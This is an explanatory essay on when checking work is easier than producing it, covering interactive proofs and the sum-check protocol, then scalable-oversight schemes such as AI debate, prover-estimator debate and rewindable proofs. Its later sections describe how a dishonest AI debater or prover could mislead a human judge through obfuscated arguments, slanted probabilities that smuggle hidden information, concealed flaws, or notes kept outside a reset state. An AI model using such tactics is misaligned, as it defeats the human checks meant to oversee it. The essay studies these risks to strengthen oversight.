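Several commenters thought the producer in the halting example had left out half the work. One asked how the producer knows that the program halts. If the producer can prove it, the proof should come with the program. If the producer followed a method that yields only halting programs, the record of that method can replace a proof. A checker who receives neither has to reconstruct what the producer already had.

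Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how a reason can make checking much easier. A program using the method replaces a pair (a, b) with (b, the remainder when a is divided by b) and repeats until the second number is 0. From (48, 18) it goes to (18, 12), then (12, 6), then (6, 0), and the answer is 6. Testing the program on a thousand pairs would not show whether it halts on every pair. It does, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor. The second number therefore falls in every round, and a whole number cannot keep falling without reaching 0. This argument takes a minute to check and covers every pair.

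A more formal reply supports the general principle itself. A *proof system* for a yes-or-no problem is a rule for what counts as a proof of "yes", together with a procedure for checking such proofs. If a producer has a method A that finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise, we can define a new proof system in which every proof is blank and the checker just runs A. The new system is as sound as the old one, and checking in it takes no more work than producing did. So if the parties may use any sound and complete proof system, checking can't be harder than producing. *The P vs. NP Problem* (Vadhan, 2021) uses the same construction to prove that NP contains P.

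The reply is correct, but a guarantee that checking takes no more work than producing is little help to someone who delegates because the work is beyond them. The guarantee also requires a method A, and none exists for halting, since a method that correctly reported failure for every program without a proof would solve the halting problem. Aaronson makes the corresponding point about mathematics in *P vs. NP for Dummies*. People can go through possible proofs one by one, but no algorithm can tell which statements have a proof or disproof and which have neither.

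The reply also uses "producing" differently from Wentworth. In the reply, it means finding a proof about a problem that somebody else has set, whereas Wentworth's producer can choose the program. Vadhan (2021), in *The P vs. NP Problem*, distinguishes the two cases. When a task has many acceptable answers, a fast way to find one does not make the others easy to check, and checking some may even be undecidable. Wentworth's checker must be able to handle those other answers, even though his producer can choose an easy one.

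Another commenter narrows the gap by considering a producer who used a fast method that makes some random choices. If the producer hands over those choices, the checker can rerun the method and see whether it gives the same candidate. In the semiprime example, the choices are the two primes. Without them the checker would have to guess, and 300 random yes-or-no choices allow about 10^90 combinations. But rerunning the method proves only where the candidate came from, which shows that the candidate is good if somebody has already established that the method always produces good ones.

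### Producers who want to mislead

Wentworth argued that checking is hard because the checker has to work for any input, not because some cases are borderline. This matters most when there is an adversary, "possibly implicit". A producer who wanted to pass off a bad pile of sand would look for a case that the checker would wrongly think was clear. Instead of delivering a borderline pile of 6.0000001 inches, they would put a thin layer of sand over an upturned bucket. The checker would see a clear foot-high pile and have no reason to send it back.

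Whether this defeats the send-it-back rule depends on what "clear" means. If a program counts as clear only when it passes an exact test, such as having no loops, then it makes no difference who wrote it or why, because the soundness of the check doesn't depend on the producer's honesty. If "clear" means that the program looks fine to a careful reader, the producer can write a faulty program that looks fine to that reader.

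A program that sets n to 0, then keeps adding 1 and stops only when n is negative, looks as if it will run forever. But many computers store such a number in 32 bits, and on those where it wraps around, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648, so the program stops. Christiano had this sort of trick in mind when he granted that a program might look as if it obviously never halts and yet halt. He strongly expected that someone could then point out the mistake and that he would see it, as most readers can see this one after a sentence of explanation.

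Wentworth made the same objection to the everyday examples, arguing that they are a biased sample because people tend to delegate tasks whose results are easy to check. He also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if the penalty for including an error were also death, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

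He said that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. For example, if a fraud brings in $100 when undetected and leaves the culprit $500 worse off when caught, it loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. This works when the producer fears the penalty and the victim can absorb the damage.

### Confirming a flaw and confirming that there is none

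Wentworth and Christiano came closest to agreeing about security. Wentworth said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed for arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But he argued that checking is still easier than producing when the task is to find weaknesses, since confirming one that somebody points out is usually easy. Like Leike, he expected AI systems to point them out.

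A third commenter asked how this ends if the AI reports a problem, people fix it, and they ask again until it reports nothing. People wanted a trustworthy statement that the software does exactly what they intended. That is a claim of the co-NP kind, and the repeated fixing hasn't supplied a certificate for it. The same commenter noted that repairs can conflict. It is easy to design a medical test that never misses a sick person, by calling everyone sick, or one that never alarms a healthy person, by calling everyone healthy, but it is hard to design one that does both.

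If a critic reports no flaw, that is some evidence that there is none, and how strong the evidence is depends on the critic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all programs of a certain type contain a serious flaw.

| If a flaw exists, the critic reports it | Chance that a flaw remains after the critic reports nothing |
|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | about 9% |
| 5 times in 10 | about 33% |
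| Never, because it conceals flaws | 50% |

The critic's report is the same in all three rows, so people have to learn the rate in the left-hand column some other way, for example by planting flaws, as researchers do in some experiments with critic models. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those a hostile producer would choose. Christiano's division of labour therefore works well for removing flaws, but it gives people a reason to stop looking only when they have good grounds to trust the search.

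### Counterexamples that nobody would notice

As a counterexample, Christiano asked for a piece of software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that if such cases existed, he would usually expect not to notice them, and that people shown one would have trouble recognizing it. He therefore considered not having seen any "very weak evidence" that they are rare. As indirect evidence he mentioned jury trials, which he called notoriously unreliable. He took this to suggest that an ordinary juror may be unable to confirm a hole in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer points it out.

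The jury example is weak. Another commenter listed other possible causes, such as courts explaining the criteria badly or jurors choosing to ignore them, and thought that jurors sincerely failing to follow the arguments was probably the least important cause.

Wentworth's main point is sound but limited, and Christiano had a good answer to it. Flaws vary in how hard they are to confirm, so if some were impossible to recognise, there should also be others that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and people would notice those. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers write harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

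This is some evidence for software, but the contest's published winners are likely to be tricks that people can explain, because judges can hardly give a prize for a trick they don't understand. The answer is much weaker outside software. A flawed research programme or a bad strategy may never lead to an event, like a successful attack, that settles who was right, so Wentworth's worry about unnoticed counterexamples is harder to dismiss there.

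### Two tasks called "checking"

Wentworth and his critics reached opposite conclusions partly because they gave the checker different jobs. Wentworth's checker receives only a program and must judge every program correctly. The checker in the replies receives a program with a reason and may refuse it.

| What the checker must do | Halting | Semiprime |
|---|---|---|
| Judge any candidate, with nothing attached | No method works for every program | About as hard as factoring, as far as anyone knows |
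| Judge a candidate that comes with a reason, and send back the rest | Follow the proof that it halts | One multiplication and two primality tests |
| Confirm a flaw that somebody points out | Follow a proof that it runs forever | Multiply three supplied factors together |

Wentworth has shown that an exact criterion does not by itself make checking easier than producing, and that no checker, however skilled, can judge every program. He has not shown that delegating requires judging every candidate, because people who delegate can usually refuse work they do not understand. His critics have shown that a producer who can prove a candidate is good can pass on the proof, and that a sound test of the proof protects the checker even if the producer is dishonest. That protection requires an exact test of the reasons, but an engineer defending a design or an adviser defending a strategy usually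 offers an argument that another person must judge, and a dishonest producer can tailor the argument to mislead that person.

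## Interactive proofs: how a weak checker can test a stronger prover

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker who asks random questions and tolerates a tiny chance of error can test claims for which nobody knows a short certificate. The test works even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power, because it is much harder to prepare misleading answers to questions that haven't been asked yet.

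### Freivalds' test

An early example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 for products of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The fastest known method needs roughly n^2.37 steps for n × n matrices, but Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes it as impractical. Suppose somebody supplies a matrix C and claims that it equals A × B. The checker can test the claim without multiplying A by B:

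1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a list x of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the resulting list.
3. Multiply C by x, and accept if this gives the same list as step 2.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes at most a million multiplications, so a round takes at most three million. The two lists always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong. To see why, suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong, and fix every coin toss except the j-th. Switching that toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two lists in row i by the size of the error, so the difference is nonzero for at least one of the two results.

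After twenty rounds with fresh coin tosses, the probability of accepting a wrong matrix is at most 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the number the schoolbook method uses.

The checker must toss the coins after receiving C. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover writes 51 instead of 50. With x = (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the checker rejects. With x = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), because multiplying by this x leaves out the second column. A prover who knew that x would be (1, 0) could write anything in that column without being caught.

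Ordinary spot checks are much weaker. If one of the million entries is wrong, recomputing 20 at random finds it only once in 50,000 attempts on average. Freivalds' test does better because every entry in a row can affect the sum that the checker compares.

Polynomials can spread an error even more widely. A polynomial is an expression made by adding and multiplying, such as 2 + X + X², and its degree is the highest power of X. In Thaler's example, two people want to know whether their long files are identical without sending either one. They turn each file into a polynomial by using its characters as coefficients, then compare the two polynomials at one random point. They do all arithmetic *modulo* a prime number p, meaning they keep only the remainder after division by p.

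For instance, the files (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) become 2 + X + X² and 2 + X. Modulo 11, these polynomials agree at X = 0 and differ at the other ten points, although the files differ in only one place. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. For files of a million characters and a prime above 10^12, comparing the polynomials at one random point misses a difference with probability less than one in a million. One person has to send the other only two numbers.

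### The definition

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, turned this style of checking into a general theory. In an *interactive proof* for a yes-or-no problem, a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins exchanges messages with a prover, and then accepts or rejects. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the right answer is yes, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
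- *Soundness*: if the right answer is no, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above 1/3.

These probabilities come only from the verifier's coin tosses, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how often provers lie or how skilful they are. *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that the thresholds are arbitrary because repetition improves them. If true claims always pass, the verifier can require 13 successful runs, which leaves a false claim with less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through.

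Interactive proofs are thought to need both the conversation and the small chance of error to be more powerful than NP. If a verifier could never be fooled, whatever its coin tosses, the prover could write out an entire successful conversation, including the questions, and the verifier would only have to check that it would have accepted. That transcript is a certificate, so the problem is in NP. If the verifier may toss coins but the prover sends only one message, most theorists think the proofs are also no more powerful than NP.

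Anyone can copy a certificate and use it to convince someone else, but a transcript of an interactive proof convinces only those who trust that the verifier chose each question after the previous answer. A dishonest prover and verifier could have written the questions to suit the answers.

### The sum-check protocol

In 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol*, the most important tool for building interactive proofs. It tests a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

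Take g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4. An honest prover convinces the verifier as follows:

1. The prover claims a total of 4 and sends 4X, which is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), the sum with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and works out 4 × 5 = 20. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
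3. The prover sends 5 + 10X, which is g(5, X). The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 15, add up to 20. It picks another random number, say 7, and works out 5 + 70 = 75.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 5. It can't send 4X, because the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it has to send another expression of the form a + bX, such as 5X. The expressions 5X and 4X agree only at X = 0, so 96 of the verifier's 97 possible choices leave the prover with another false claim to defend.

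If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to keep claiming that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 25, when the sum is really 20. It might send 5 + 15X, which passes the next check because 5 + 20 = 25. But this equals the true expression, 5 + 10X, only at X = 0. If the verifier then picks 7, the false expression gives 110, which is 13 modulo 97. The verifier finds that g(5, 7) is 75 and rejects.

The prover's false claim goes undetected only if one of the two random choices lands on the single number where its false expression is right. The chance of that is at most 2/97, or about 2%. With m variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime p, the chance is at most md/p. This bound holds only if the verifier rejects expressions of degree above d, since a false expression of high degree could agree with the true one at many points. Practical systems use numbers at least 128 bits long, which makes the chance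 negligible. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) aims to prove the bound in a form that a program can check.

With two variables, the verifier could have added the four values itself. With 100 variables, there are 2^100 values to add, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g.

### Showing that a formula has no solution

The protocol can support claims that no solution exists, which NP certificates handle badly. For the 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses from the earlier comparison of solving with checking, the verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other, so its total over all 2^100 assignments is the number of solutions.

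If the formula has no solution, the prover claims a total of 0 and defends the claim by sum-check. The prime p has to be larger than 2^100, because otherwise a formula with exactly p solutions would also give 0. With a prime just above 2^128, the prover sends at most 1,360 numbers, or about 22 kilobytes, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 1 in 10^35. The verifier's last step takes about as much work as checking a single assignment.

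So a short conversation can establish that the formula has no solution. It can also establish that a program never crashes, within stated limits on input length and running time, because such claims can be translated into formulas. In principle, this could give people the evidence they lack when an AI assistant reports that it found no bugs.

The difficulty is that the prover Thaler describes has to evaluate the polynomial at more than 2^100 points. The fast solvers for formulas of this size don't directly help, because the prover also has to answer questions about points such as x₁ = 5 that don't correspond to any assignment.

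### IP = PSPACE

Progress was fast in late 1989. Two years earlier, Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found evidence that interactive proofs might be little more powerful than NP, or at least that the usual proof methods could not show otherwise. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, Nisan found a multi-prover proof system for the permanent on 27 November. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan followed on 13 December with a single-prover protocol for counting problems. On 26 December Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE.

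One half of the theorem, that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, is fairly easy to prove. An algorithm with a polynomial amount of memory can play out every possible conversation, one at a time, and work out the best prover's chance of success.

The harder half is showing that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Thaler's version of the argument starts with a program whose entire state fits in, say, 100 bits, so it has at most 2^100 states. A matrix has a row and a column for each state, with an entry of 1 if the program moves from the row's state to the column's state in one step, and 0 otherwise. Squaring the matrix gives the two-step moves, squaring the result gives the four-step moves, and so on. After 100 squarings, one entry shows whether the program ever reaches the state that means "yes".

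The verifier could never write these matrices down, but it can test claims about them with sum-check, because each entry of a squared matrix is a sum over all the intermediate states. A sum-check on the hundredth matrix leaves the verifier with claims about the ninety-ninth at two random points, and another exchange combines them into a claim about one point. Repeating this down to the first matrix takes about 10,000 rounds in total and leaves one claim about that matrix, which the verifier can test directly from the program's rules.

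The theorem applies to the two-player game on the 100-variable formula. A prover can convince a polynomial-time checker that the first player can force a win, or that the first player can't, without supplying the enormous book of answers. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that a randomised polynomial-time checker is as powerful here as a clever opponent. The checker only has to ask random questions about a polynomial version of the game and needs no skill at playing it.

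The theorem applies only to games that end after a polynomial number of moves. Chess on boards of any size can go on for exponentially many moves and probably lies outside PSPACE. Another theorem from this period, MIP = NEXP, implies that a checker could handle even this kind of chess by questioning two provers who can't communicate. Thaler compares them to suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. But he calls the assumption that the provers don't share the questions unrealistic in most cryptographic settings, where there is typically only one prover.

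### Provers that can do the work

Early papers on interactive proofs treated the prover as Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power. For a program that uses S bits of memory, Shamir's prover takes at least about 2^(S log S) steps, which can be exponentially more than the program itself takes. When the prover is a real computer or AI system, the verifier needs a protocol that the prover can finish running.

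*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes an interactive proof, first presented in 2008, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input. The paper calls this prover a "muggle", a person without magic. Researchers call proofs of this kind *doubly efficient*.

The protocol treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications, with the input at the bottom and the answer at the top. The prover claims an answer, and a sum-check turns that claim into one about the layer below. The parties repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier can check directly. The prover's work can be proportional to the size of the calculation. The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, so the protocol saves the verifier a lot of work when many steps run in parallel, but little when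 each of a trillion steps depends on the one before. Other protocols exist for long calculations that need little memory.

One of Thaler's simpler examples counts triangles in a network. Suppose a table records which of 1,024 people know each other, and a triangle is any three people who all know one another. There are about 178 million possible groups of three. A list of triangles would show that there are at least as many as it contains, but not that it is complete. The prover can use a sum-check to show that the total is right, sending about 90 numbers over 30 rounds. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the million or so entries in the table.

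The verifier does not have to keep the data. A business that stores its records with a cloud provider can choose its random point in advance, evaluate the data's polynomial at that point while uploading the records, and keep only the point and the resulting value. It can later use them for the final check on an answer, as long as the provider does not learn the point beforehand.

### Succinct proofs

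Many applications need a proof that anyone can check later without interacting with the prover. Length is another problem. ZKProof (2020) notes that for NP statements, sum-check alone doesn't produce a proof much shorter than the certificate, and that strong evidence suggests no interactive proof can. Cryptography avoids both problems by giving up soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. A cheating prover could still succeed, but only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

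One ingredient is a *commitment*, a short code that binds the prover to a long document, so that the prover can later reveal single values from it but can't change them. The other is Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's technique for removing the conversation. Instead of waiting for the verifier's random numbers, the prover calculates each one by applying a cryptographic hash to everything it has sent so far. The prover can't know the number before settling on a message, and changing the message changes the number. But it can try many messages in private, which is one reason such systems need a failure probability as low as 1 in 2^128.

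The resulting *succinct proofs*, or SNARKs, are short and quick to check. General-purpose versions were impractical for a long time, because a direct implementation of the theory would have taken the prover trillions of years even for a short calculation. Thaler reports that they became practical during the decade before 2023, though they still required a lot of computation, especially from the prover. Blockchains are now a major use. The sum-check protocol is still used in SNARKs, and a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains it in the documentation for Jolt, a current proof system.

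The cryptographic assumptions behind succinct proofs are unproven, and Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether relying on them to supervise AI is prudent. They cite the AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a paper that uses those results to attack the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, a standard basis for cryptography. Even if the attack is correct, it may not be faster than existing methods at the key sizes in use, and the same is true of the new 3-SAT algorithms at practical sizes. Freivalds' test and the sum-check protocol are not affected, because their soundness does not depend on any problem being hard.

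### What the verifier needs in writing

All these protocols require an exact description of the calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the classical results assume a computation "given in a well-defined mathematical manner". The proof shows that the answer follows from that computation, but not that it was the right computation to run. If a company asks a cloud provider to run a sales forecast, a proof can show that the provider ran the company's program on the company's data, but the forecast may still be badly wrong. Running a language model is also a long series of arithmetic steps, so a prover could show that a particular model wrote a particular essay without showing that anything in the essay is true.

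Some researchers train models to supply an interactive proof with each answer. Chen and colleagues note that this work concerns computations that already have such proofs. The classical protocols do not apply when a computation consults an oracle, such as a human judge or the web.

They stop working because the calculation must also have an algebraic form. In the last step of the sum-check example, the verifier used a formula for g to work out g(5, 7), although the original question was only about 0s and 1s. A panel of architects can compare a building with an atrium to one without, which amounts to judging the design at 1 and at 0. But no one can say how good the building is when the atrium variable equals 5, so a verifier who relies on the panel's judgement has nothing to compare with the prover's final number.

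## Debate and other proofs that rest on human judgement

People who delegate a building, a contract or a research project want work that competent people would approve of, and nobody has a formula for that approval. Theorists model the approval as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings cannot be inspected in a proof. The sum-check protocol fails with such an oracle, as the atrium example showed.

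A proof *relativizes* if it still works when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, whom Chen and colleagues quote, says an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety.

Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract of 10,000 passages and claims that a good lawyer would approve every one. If one passage is bad and the lawyer reads 100 at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. The system's assurances about the other 9,900 don't help her, because a dishonest system would give the same ones. Fortnow and Sipser used a similar argument to show that, with a suitable oracle, some co-NP claims have no interactive proof.

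### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI models defend opposite answers, and a human judge decides which wins. In the contract example, the second model only has to point out the bad passage, and the lawyer reads one passage instead of 10,000.

A longer argument works in a similar way. Say the question is whether a 300-page supply contract lets the supplier raise prices in the first year:

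1. Alice, one of the models, says that it does not.
2. Bob says that it does, because clause 41 allows increases when costs rise.
3. Alice replies that clause 41 requires written notice, and that clause 7 forbids such notices in the first year.
4. Bob replies that clause 7 makes an exception for fuel costs.
5. The judge reads clause 7 and sees whether the exception is there.

Each reply narrows the dispute. By relying on clause 7, Alice accepts that clause 41 would otherwise allow an increase. Bob's whole case then depends on one sentence that the judge can read.

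The theory behind debate assumes perfect play. In the game on the 100-variable formula, for example, a debater who claims that the first player can force a win plays that side, and the opponent plays the other. If both play perfectly, the debater with the true claim wins, and the judge only has to check 420 clauses at the end. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

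This result relativizes because the judge rules only on positions that the players reach. A lawyer's opinion of a finished contract could replace the 420 clauses without changing the argument. The debaters have to predict her opinion but don't need a formula for it.

But the judge needs a second model that is able and willing to expose the first. If Bob doesn't notice the fuel exception in the supply contract, or gains by keeping quiet about it, the judge wrongly rules for Alice. Developers can discourage silence by training each model to win, but the two models also need comparable ability, and refuting a lie has to be easier than telling one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledged that this last condition might not always hold. Guan and colleagues object that debate in effect puts one of the powerful models on the judge's side, whereas people most need oversight when they don't know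 whether they can trust any model.

### Debaters with limited time

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped this assumption in their doubly efficient debate protocols. In the simplest case, the task is a written procedure that requires human judgement at some steps. Alice carries out the whole procedure and records every step, including the answers she expects the human to give. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

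People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another version allows for judgements that are partly random. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the outcome is "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob produce a random number together, so that neither can steer it. The number and Alice's probability determine whether the record says "yes" or "no".
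3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge obtains many fresh answers to that one question and compares them with Alice's figure. Alice loses if the gap is too large, and otherwise Bob loses.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

The protocol's main attraction is that the number of human answers in step 4 does not grow with the length of the record. The number does depend on K, which measures how much the verdict changes when the human answers shift slightly. Even for K = 1, the constants that Holland and colleagues give require accuracy to one part in 600 and about 20 million answers to a single question. Proofs often use wasteful constants, so a practical version might need far fewer answers. But measuring evenly divided opinion to one part in 600 takes at least tens of thousands of answers.

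Holland and colleagues use this protocol to show that a debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Alice can win with probabilities that are slightly off, so she can choose the direction of the error. Similarly, a debater with several true arguments can pick the ones that leave a particular impression. The paper models a debater who wants to win and also to pass the judge information about a hidden fact that has no bearing on the question. The information she can pass per round grows with the square of the bias, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater who halves the bias to be safe can therefore pass the same amount of information over four times as many rounds.

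They propose that the cross-examiner also look for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds. This leaves less room for bias but gives the verifier more work. Their mathematical results measure the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it, so they do not show how far a real debater could sway a real person.

Another limit of doubly efficient debate is that Alice has to write the whole record. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation written out so that people can judge it may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system can follow a short version itself. The debaters would then have to break the question into parts and argue over only one path, down to a piece that a person can judge.

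### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Following one path works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent the honest one from finding it. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules when dishonest debaters found ways to win. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and chose a convenient meaning later. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, and this copy did not know which part of the argument the opponent had attacked.

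They found no rule that stopped *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. To build one, a debater with a doubtful answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the claim is true and supports her answer, then does the same with further claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains a false claim that the conclusion depends on, but neither she nor her opponent knows which one.

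Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have two prime factors, although nobody has published them. The honest debater claims that it has factors, and supports this with a test for primes and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those two statements must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number. The honest debater can say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

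In this example the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is the harder problem, so that failing to find the mistake is weaker evidence that there is none. Making that case was much harder for the physics questions, which included one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the questions they studied, and saw no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 parts each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to favour the honest side.

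In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step she checks is fine. If 1,000 steps contain one flaw, checking 50 of them at random finds it 5% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. In terms of complexity theory, they said, a debate between debaters that run in polynomial time can justify roughly the conclusions that one prover could justify in a single message to a coin-tossing verifier.

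The problem, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is that a dishonest debater can make an honest opponent do much more work than the dishonest one did. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to reduce this imbalance. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true without having to find the false one. The prover must then say which estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

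In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance of being established. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which she can't reliably do without knowing where the flaw is.

But a dishonest estimator can also give 99.9% to every step of a sound argument, and a judge could hardly tell 99.9% from certainty. The guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps make little difference to the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 indispensable steps isn't stable, while one that rests on five separate experiments, any three of which would be enough, is much closer to being stable. An honest prover has to find a stable argument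 for a true conclusion, and nobody has shown that research conclusions usually have one.

### One prover and a spot check

If an argument still holds despite a few mistakes, the second debater may be unnecessary. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. The contract with one bad passage shows why, since the verdict depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only *robust computations*, whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

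If a robust computation gives a false output, more than a fraction ε of the answers it used must be wrong. A verifier that checks randomly chosen answers with the oracle therefore needs at most about 1/ε checks on average to find a wrong one, and the probability that t checks find only correct answers is below (1 − ε)^t.

| ε: share of answers that can change without affecting the output | Spot checks needed to miss a false output less than once in a million |
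|---|---|
| 30% | 39 |
| 10% | 132 |
| 1% | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 13,809 |

These numbers don't depend on how many answers the computation uses. But the prover must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. One protocol from Chen and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question and answer, and sends a commitment to the list.
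2. It gives a succinct proof that these answers lead to the claimed output. This part has an exact description, so the classical methods apply.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers in the list are wrong, the list passes step 3 with probability below 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers this further. Chen and colleagues also have versions that need no cryptography but require more work from the verifier.

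A 60 to 40 vote among 10,000 reviewers is robust, because someone would have to change at least 1,000 answers to overturn the majority. The claim that a contract has no bad passage is not robust, because one answer in 10,000 can overturn it. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust. This protects against a careless reviewer but does little for the contract. With nine lawyers on each of 10,000 passages, five false answers on the same passage, out of 90,000 in total, could still get a bad passage approved. Finding one of the five would take about 15,000 spot checks on average, more than the 10,000 judgements needed to read every passage once. So claims that there is no flaw anywhere tend not to be robust.

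The proofs also treat the oracle as a fixed function, but a person's answers to the same question vary. Suppose a reviewer departs from her usual answer 1% of the time. An honest prover who predicts her usual answers would pass all 1,375 spot checks only about once in a million attempts. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but that works only if ε is well above 1%.

Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that are low-degree polynomials, such as a suitably encoded database. The verifier then needs only one query, at a random point. But the value at that point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts must already have processed the whole database.

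Guan and colleagues can reduce the work needed for the spot check because a verifier can reset an AI model but not a human witness. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. In these *rewindable proofs*, restoring the model replaces the cryptographic commitment, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't also restore, such as an outside file.

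They tested the method on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts a digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time on random pixels. The computation queried it on as many as 2^26 (67 million) random views of one image and reported whether the classifier assigned most of them to a given digit. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, regardless of the number of views. This follows from the table's formula, because ε stayed a little above 0.3, and at that value 76 checks miss a false output about once in two trillion times. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

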